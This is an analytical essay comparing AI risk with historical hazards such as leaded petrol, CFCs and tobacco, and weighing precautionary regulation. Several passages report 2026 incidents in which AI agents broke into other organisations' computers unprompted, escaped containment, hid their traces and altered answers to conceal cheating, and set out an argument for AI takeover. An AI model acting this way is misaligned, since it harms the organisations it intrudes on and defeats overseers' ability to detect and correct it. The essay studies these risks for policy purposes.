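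Companies that replace models quickly can also correct them quickly, as with the flattering update, which is an advantage over leaded petrol. But if a harm takes two years to show up, the company may have replaced the model several times by then without knowing whether it has fixed the problem.

### Predictions made before the systems existed

Nobody foresaw the danger of CFCs when they went on sale, but people discussed the dangers of AI decades before anyone could build the systems they had in mind. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

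AI developers therefore cannot claim ignorance, as Midgley could have about the ozone layer. But an early warning can be too vague to act on. In his 1922 letter, Clark named a product, a poison and the busy streets where the dust would collect, whereas Good could not say which machine would be dangerous, or when.

Later forecasters gave dates and numbers, so their forecasts can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

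| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | AI apparently solved one in September 2026, and hundreds of other important problems by October |
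| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Not expected (most forecasters) | None so far |

These forecasts are better evidence than memories of what people expected because the forecasters wrote them down beforehand, so hindsight bias cannot change them. Todd chose which forecasts to score, but he included his own failures, such as the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

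The scores mostly measure forecasts of what AI can do, but harm also depends on what people use it for, how it behaves and what safeguards are in place. The scores therefore don't show that people who forecast disaster are right, even though those people tended to expect rapid progress. In the last row of the table, AI far exceeded expectations in mathematics while the economy carried on much as forecasters had expected. Similarly, Henderson correctly predicted the spread of leaded petrol but greatly overestimated the dose.

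The forecasts are also correlated with one another. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would continue. It did, so people who had assumed it would not were wrong about many questions at once, and their errors are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones.

The scores do undermine the reassurance that dangerous abilities are too far off to worry about. Anyone who put off preparing for AI-assisted hacking because experts thought it was decades away now has reason to distrust such estimates. However, a forecast of human extinction can never be scored in this way, because its outcome is unknown until the date passes and nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

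### Switching off a model and recalling its weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw the model from every user at once. No drug company could do that with a drug it had already sold, as the search for bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide showed.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer, change it and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall them.

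The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, has published the weights of its Kimi models. A developer that publishes weights has to take its precautions beforehand, because if the model later turns out to be dangerous, neither the developer nor its government can do much about the copies that others have downloaded.

CFCs posed a similar problem, because gas already in the air kept destroying ozone after production stopped. The comparison is not exact, because software owners can use AI to find and repair the weaknesses that an old model might attack, though not all of them will do so in time.

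Publishing a model's weights helps research, though, because researchers can keep studying the model for as long as somebody has a copy. By contrast, outsiders can no longer repeat their ChatGPT experiments with GPT-4o, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Published weights therefore make it easier to establish a harm but much harder to act on the finding. This is a reason to test these models more strictly before release than models a company can switch off.

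### Disasters that nobody could learn from

After each disaster in the table, people could still investigate it and change the rules. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that societies can't rely on learning this way from a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They would have to foresee the danger and prevent it the first time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want governments to halt frontier AI development, apply this reasoning to AI. Soares and Yudkowsky also contributed to *The Problem*, in which Bensinger and colleagues (2025) set out the underlying argument. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

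1. AI will not stop at human ability. In the game of Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
2. An AI that far surpasses people will pursue goals, and with present methods they will very probably be the wrong ones.
3. People could not stop such a system once it existed.
4. Weaker systems will not fail in ways that make the danger clear enough for people to respond properly.
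5. The first clear disaster would therefore also be the last.

The fourth step matters most here because, if it is right, smaller accidents cannot do for AI what the thalidomide disaster did for drug safety. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) defend it in *Will there be warning shots?* by comparing AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

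They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an accident. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might blame bad users and argue for building better AI for defence. The COVID pandemic partly supports this expectation. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet most research that makes viruses more dangerous continued.

If the first four steps are true, the conclusion follows, and waiting for proof of harm would be a far worse mistake for AI than it was for lead. But we have to judge whether they are true from evidence about AI rather than from the drug and chemical histories, because no product in the table could act to prevent its own withdrawal.

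In the CFC case, balloon measurements confirmed several steps in Molina and Rowland's mechanism before anyone had measured the damage. The incidents of 2026 likewise confirmed that agents would break into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. Nobody has confirmed the third step in the AI case, that people could not stop a more capable system. Chemists in 1976 also had an accepted theory of how the remaining steps would work, and AI researchers have no comparable theory.

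### AI as normal technology

Other researchers think societies will have time to correct their mistakes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity as a normal technology too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument on the difference between inventing a method and using it. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and people then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next.

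This slowness gives people a chance to find faults while the stakes are low. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They oppose restricting AI based on estimated probabilities, because no similar past events exist from which to calculate them. Instead they favour resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Better computer security, for example, would help against both criminals and rogue AI.

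Their objection to invented probabilities is sound, and it applies to the Hand formula whenever *P* is a guess, but an unknown probability should not be treated as zero. Ozone loss from CFCs was a speculative risk by their definition in 1974, yet the governments that banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 were right to act. The ban's low cost helped. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the practice of giving speculative risks less priority.

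After the break-ins, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now call for much more investment in controlling AI agents and for companies to be liable for what their agents do.

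They still think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, the idea that AI will show dangerous behaviour before it can do catastrophic damage. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

### The evidence from 2026

Economic evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI's abilities have grown enormously without large effects on GDP or employment. But use at work has grown somewhat faster than expected. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted 4%.

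Their essay also made two testable predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites other contests and concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions. The prediction may still be just about correct, but it will probably be wrong soon.

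The other prediction was that AI would not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is harder to test. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, includes a test of whether people would give up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity willingly, so such a test does not show whether AI could persuade them to do something dangerous.

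Slow adoption also does not protect against some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so nobody had adopted them. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay critical of Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they may be nearly right about the labour market in 2035 but calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk. One group of terrorists could use AI to build such a weapon even if most businesses had barely begun to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on screening purchases of dangerous materials, which would help only if it worked every time.

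Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions have also had mixed results. In 2025 they wrote that people had met the warning signs with a "collective shrug" and that further escape attempts would not be news. In 2026 such attempts made news around the world, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work, and European officials began asking questions. But many security experts blamed the break-ins on poor computer security, the kind of narrower explanation Yudkowsky and Soares had expected people to prefer.

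The claim that AI shows its faults early also has a selection problem, because we would not know about any agents that hid their traces well. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. The incidents show only that some dangerous behaviour becomes visible early.

Much now depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like this breaks the pattern. METR examined how far the process had gone at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that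 AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

A doubling does not show that progress will keep accelerating by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but considers an explosion of progress afterwards only moderately more likely than before. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

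Outsiders cannot fully check the findings about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Merck could not have given a similar reason for its incomplete heart attack figures, because publishing them would not have helped anyone make a more dangerous drug. An AI company can have a genuine safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one, and the public has no easy way to tell which reason explains a given redaction.

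## Which lessons about early warning and precaution carry over

The European Environment Agency drew 12 lessons from the 14 cases in its first volume. By Hesse's test, a lesson should apply to AI if whatever made it necessary in those cases is also present in AI development. The table shortens the lessons and sorts them by this test.

| Lesson | Verdict for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look for blind spots in scientific knowledge | Carries over | Developers still have more reason to study what a product can do than what harm it may cause |
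| Reduce obstacles between disciplines | Carries over | AI researchers make little use of what engineers know about accidents |
| Allow for real-world conditions | Carries over | Test results are a poor guide to what happens in use |
| Scrutinise claimed benefits as well as risks | Carries over | Sellers still gain by overstating benefits |
| Use the knowledge of lay people | Carries over | Users and families often notice harm first |
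| Keep regulators independent of interested parties | Carries over | Developers employ most of the experts and hold most of the evidence |
| Reduce institutional obstacles to action | Carries over | Precaution costs a company money now, while other people bear much of the later harm |
| Monitor for the long term and research early warnings | Needs a new form | Monitoring is still necessary, but models change too quickly for long studies of a fixed product |
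| Compare alternatives and favour adaptable technologies | Needs a new form | A general model has no direct substitute, so the choice is mostly between ways of building and releasing it |
| Respond to ignorance as well as to known risks | Gives no clear guidance | Any new technology may have unknown dangers |
| Take account of different groups' values | Gives no clear guidance | It does not settle what to do when the groups disagree |
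| Act when there are reasonable grounds for concern | Gives no clear guidance | People disagree about which grounds are reasonable |

The seven lessons that carry over all concern how companies, scientists and governments behave. They give some support to the view that the old lessons apply to AI almost unchanged, but that support is limited because some of them, such as having independent regulators and scrutinizing sales claims, would be good advice for nearly any industry. Their relevance to AI therefore doesn't show that AI resembles asbestos. The agency also drew its lessons only from false negatives. Its list includes a warning against "paralysis by analysis" but none against acting on a false alarm.

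Some gaps in knowledge about hazards come from how public research money is spent. *More or less precaution?*, David Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, reports that the EU spent €28.5 billion on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades, with only about 3% going to the study of possible hazards.

Claimed benefits also need checking. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped a hospital program decide which high-risk patients should receive extra care. The model used the cost of each patient's treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not realise that their choice of measure would cause it.

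Testing under realistic conditions may matter even more for AI than it did for drugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

Long-term studies have to track something that outlasts any single model, such as a group of users or a training method used for several models.

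The advice to compare alternatives early also applies to AI, but the alternatives are different. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet as an example. The internet's first protocols served a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student lost control of a program written to count the machines online, and it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses persisted as the internet became commercial, because so much by then depended on the original design. For AI, the equivalent choices include whether to publish a model's weights and how many essential services should rely on the same model, since a fault in it could affect all of them at once.

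### What tobacco and oil companies knew

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, supported its recommendations partly with two histories of companies that knew more than they told the public.

By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the American Cancer Society had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later the first compulsory warning stated only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and the industry fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones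 on each packet. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The oil industry had early warnings about climate change. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. The engineer John Laurmann later told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. ExxonMobil also described climate projections as speculative, although its own researchers had predicted the warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

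The accuracy of ExxonMobil's climate projections should not count for much in judging the company, because nobody in 1980 could have known that they would prove right. The charge of concealment is based instead on documents from the time, which show that the company's public statements contradicted what its researchers were telling it.

Bommasani and colleagues drew several recommendations for AI from these histories:

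- **Disclosure.** Developers should publish more about their safety practices, their tests and the effects of their models. In a 2024 index of transparency, major developers scored 31% on average for information about how they reduce risks and 15% for information about their models' effects after release.
- **Outside testing.** Independent researchers should have legal protection, because some developers' terms of use let them ban people who expose flaws.
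- **Whistleblower protection.** The law may need to cover more than illegal acts, since a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.
- **Incident reports.** Developers and users should be able to report harm to a central body. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator.

They said they did not mean to suggest "the motives of frontier AI companies match those of the case study actors". They pointed out that some developers have called for transparency and published safety policies, though it is not yet clear whether those developers will live up to them.

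The caveat is fair, but most of the recommendations still hold. Tobacco and oil companies concealed what they knew mainly because outsiders could not check it and secrecy was profitable. AI developers clearly have information that outsiders cannot check, but it is less clear that they profit from silence, because their leaders talk openly about catastrophe in a way that no tobacco executive did. General warnings do not replace reports of particular failures, however, and at least one of OpenAI's lesser incidents became public ten months or more after it happened. Outside checks are useful whatever a developer's motives, since even an honest company loses little by them and gains a way to prove its honesty.

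The comparison is also weaker because tobacco and oil companies already had research to hide, while an AI developer may not know how dangerous its model is. Requiring companies to disclose evidence does not help if nobody has gathered it, so outside testing probably matters more for AI than it did for cigarettes.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents, though Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to tell what difference this would make. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require outside testing. This is a serious omission, because the history of tobacco is a stronger argument for outside testing than for disclosure. Much of the evidence against smoking was public by 1954, yet the tobacco companies still confused people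 about it.

### Waiting for evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demands for proof have often been a way to delay regulation, as when industries made them in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To show the similarity, the paper prints three unattributed quotations and invites readers to guess who was speaking. One came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress writing about AI in 2024.

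The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence that the speakers had similar motives. Bendectin's defenders also said that the evidence against the drug was insufficient, and they were right about birth defects. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp. They also criticise an article that called for evidence-based AI policy, because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California Report, which recommended much of what Casper and colleagues wanted. The two sides may therefore be closer than their language suggests.

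A better argument in the paper is that waiting may not produce the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the record in court. Unless the law requires such records, a cautious company has a reason not to keep them.

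Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Although limited knowledge may be a good reason to postpone a ban, it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner. Their paper lists 15 goals for producing evidence. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

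This distinction answers much of the case for waiting, because the threshold for acting is low when a measure imposes little burden. But Casper and colleagues understate the drawback of such rules when they describe it as a little unnecessary paperwork. Paperwork can also replace action, much as the request for further studies of leaded petrol did in 1926. A reporting rule needs to specify who will read the reports and which findings would lead to restrictions.

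Bengio and colleagues describe the broader problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but policymakers have less time to resolve it.

Rules written early can become outdated. Some apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and these became less reliable once developers learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers. Waiting is also risky, because AI can improve quickly. The review covers research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. Less than a year later, METR reported that agents could complete tasks that would take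 a person up to 27 hours, though it used a more lenient standard of success.

In July 2026 a United Nations panel also warned that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for governments to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's agreement with the safety report is weaker support than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

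The dilemma is less severe when a measure is easy to revise, as the Montreal Protocol was. For example, an AI law could expire after two years unless legislators renewed it, which would limit the harm if they had acted too early.

### Warnings inside organisations

Kroll and colleagues think the evidence needed to prevent disasters has usually existed inside the organisations responsible. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had gradually come to accept such departures from safe practice, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Boeing, under commercial pressure, argued that a new system on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker, but did not tell pilots about important differences.

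Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is no exception, because its developers are also always rushing, discourage bad news and look for technical solutions to human problems. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and incentives. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, so good test results cannot establish that a model is safe to use. The break-ins of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Anthropic blamed its own on a misunderstanding with a partner, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

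The claim that disasters were foreseen rests on a biased sample, because investigators search an organisation's files only after something has gone wrong. To know how seriously NASA should have taken the engineers, we would also need to know how often engineers had objected to launches that went well. The claim also doesn't fit CFCs, whose danger came as a surprise.

Kroll and colleagues suggest remedies that include senior posts for safety staff, rewards for people who are good at finding fault, and a serious review after every near miss. These remedies are sensible even if internal warnings are often wrong, because the burden they impose is small compared with the harm of a disaster.

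Their rejection of "existential risk" is harder to accept. They argue that worrying about hypothetical future machines distracts people from how existing systems cause harm. But in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, Bengio was describing existing systems when he said that AI agents had escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide cheating. Systems safety generally assumes that the people running a system are acting in good faith, and a rubber seal like the one that failed on Challenger cannot hide its condition from an inspector. Fraud investigation or computer security may offer better lessons than the Challenger disaster for dealing with an agent that conceals what it has done.

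### Weak and strong precaution

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also treats AI as new but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that risk rules based on the precautionary principle were designed for older AI systems and do not suit large language models, and that rules developed case by case for specific applications would be better. It also cites concerns that precaution can stifle innovation and justify protectionism.

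The novelty of language models does not clearly favour either side. If existing methods cannot manage the models' risks, that is a reason to look for better methods, but it does not show that the risks are small. Rules for specific applications would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, which happened before the models had any application.

AEI presents the EU's AI Act as a product of the precautionary principle. Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* criticises the same law for resting too heavily on the assumption that risks can be known. The Act sorts AI systems into risk categories and relies on technical standards that industry helps to write. EU environmental law, by contrast, treats uncertainty itself as a possible reason to act. The two sources disagree partly because people use "precaution" for rules of very different strength.

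The Rio Declaration, an international statement of 1992, contains a weak version, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but does not say what anyone must do. The strong version forbids the release of a product until its maker has shown that it is safe, as Joseph Aub wanted for leaded petrol in 1925. Applied to an AI developer, they would require roughly the following:

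| Stage | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitor for dangerous behaviour, even if it seems unlikely | Show beforehand that the training run will be safe |
| Testing | Isolate any test of hacking ability from the internet | Show that the model cannot escape before starting the test |
| Release | Add affordable safeguards against plausible harms | Wait until the evidence shows that the model is safe |
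| After release | Investigate credible reports and fix faults that are cheap to fix | Withdraw the model after a credible report until the developer has shown that it is safe |

The main defect of the weak version of the precautionary principle is that almost everyone can accept it. A company can agree with it and then argue that each particular precaution costs too much. But it does rule out some excuses. OpenAI and Anthropic could have isolated their hacking tests better at little cost, and uncertainty about whether an agent would escape did not justify failing to do so.

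Critics of the precautionary principle usually have its strong version in mind. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this version is self-defeating, because precautions create risks of their own. A rule that forbids anything possibly dangerous would forbid both selling a new drug and withholding it. Others object to regulating hypothetical dangers. SB 1047 addressed AI models "not yet known to exist", according to an official analysis quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on the duty to regulate AI. Critics feared that the bill would discourage research.

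No developer could currently meet the strong standard. Bengio said in the UN panel's press release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Until it can, the standard would amount to a ban on more capable models. Some of its supporters want that, but they should defend it as a ban rather than as a testing requirement.

Drug law uses a milder form of the strong precautionary principle, since the FDA requires enough evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks rather than proof that it is harmless. An AI law could do something similar for a short list of severe dangers if regulators first specified what evidence would be enough. Several developers took a step in this direction in 2025. When they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, they released the models with additional safeguards,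 as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The older cases do not clearly favour the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires producers to prove that a product is safe before they sell it. That rule would probably have kept leaded petrol off the market in 1925, since nobody could have shown that breathing the exhaust for decades was safe. But CFCs passed the safety tests of their day, and no reasonable trial of DES would have found the cancer it caused in the daughters of women who took it. Requiring proof of safety protects people only from dangers that somebody thinks to test for. The case for applying the strong version to all frontier AI models therefore has to rest mainly on the argument from irreversible harm, which needs its own evidence about AI.
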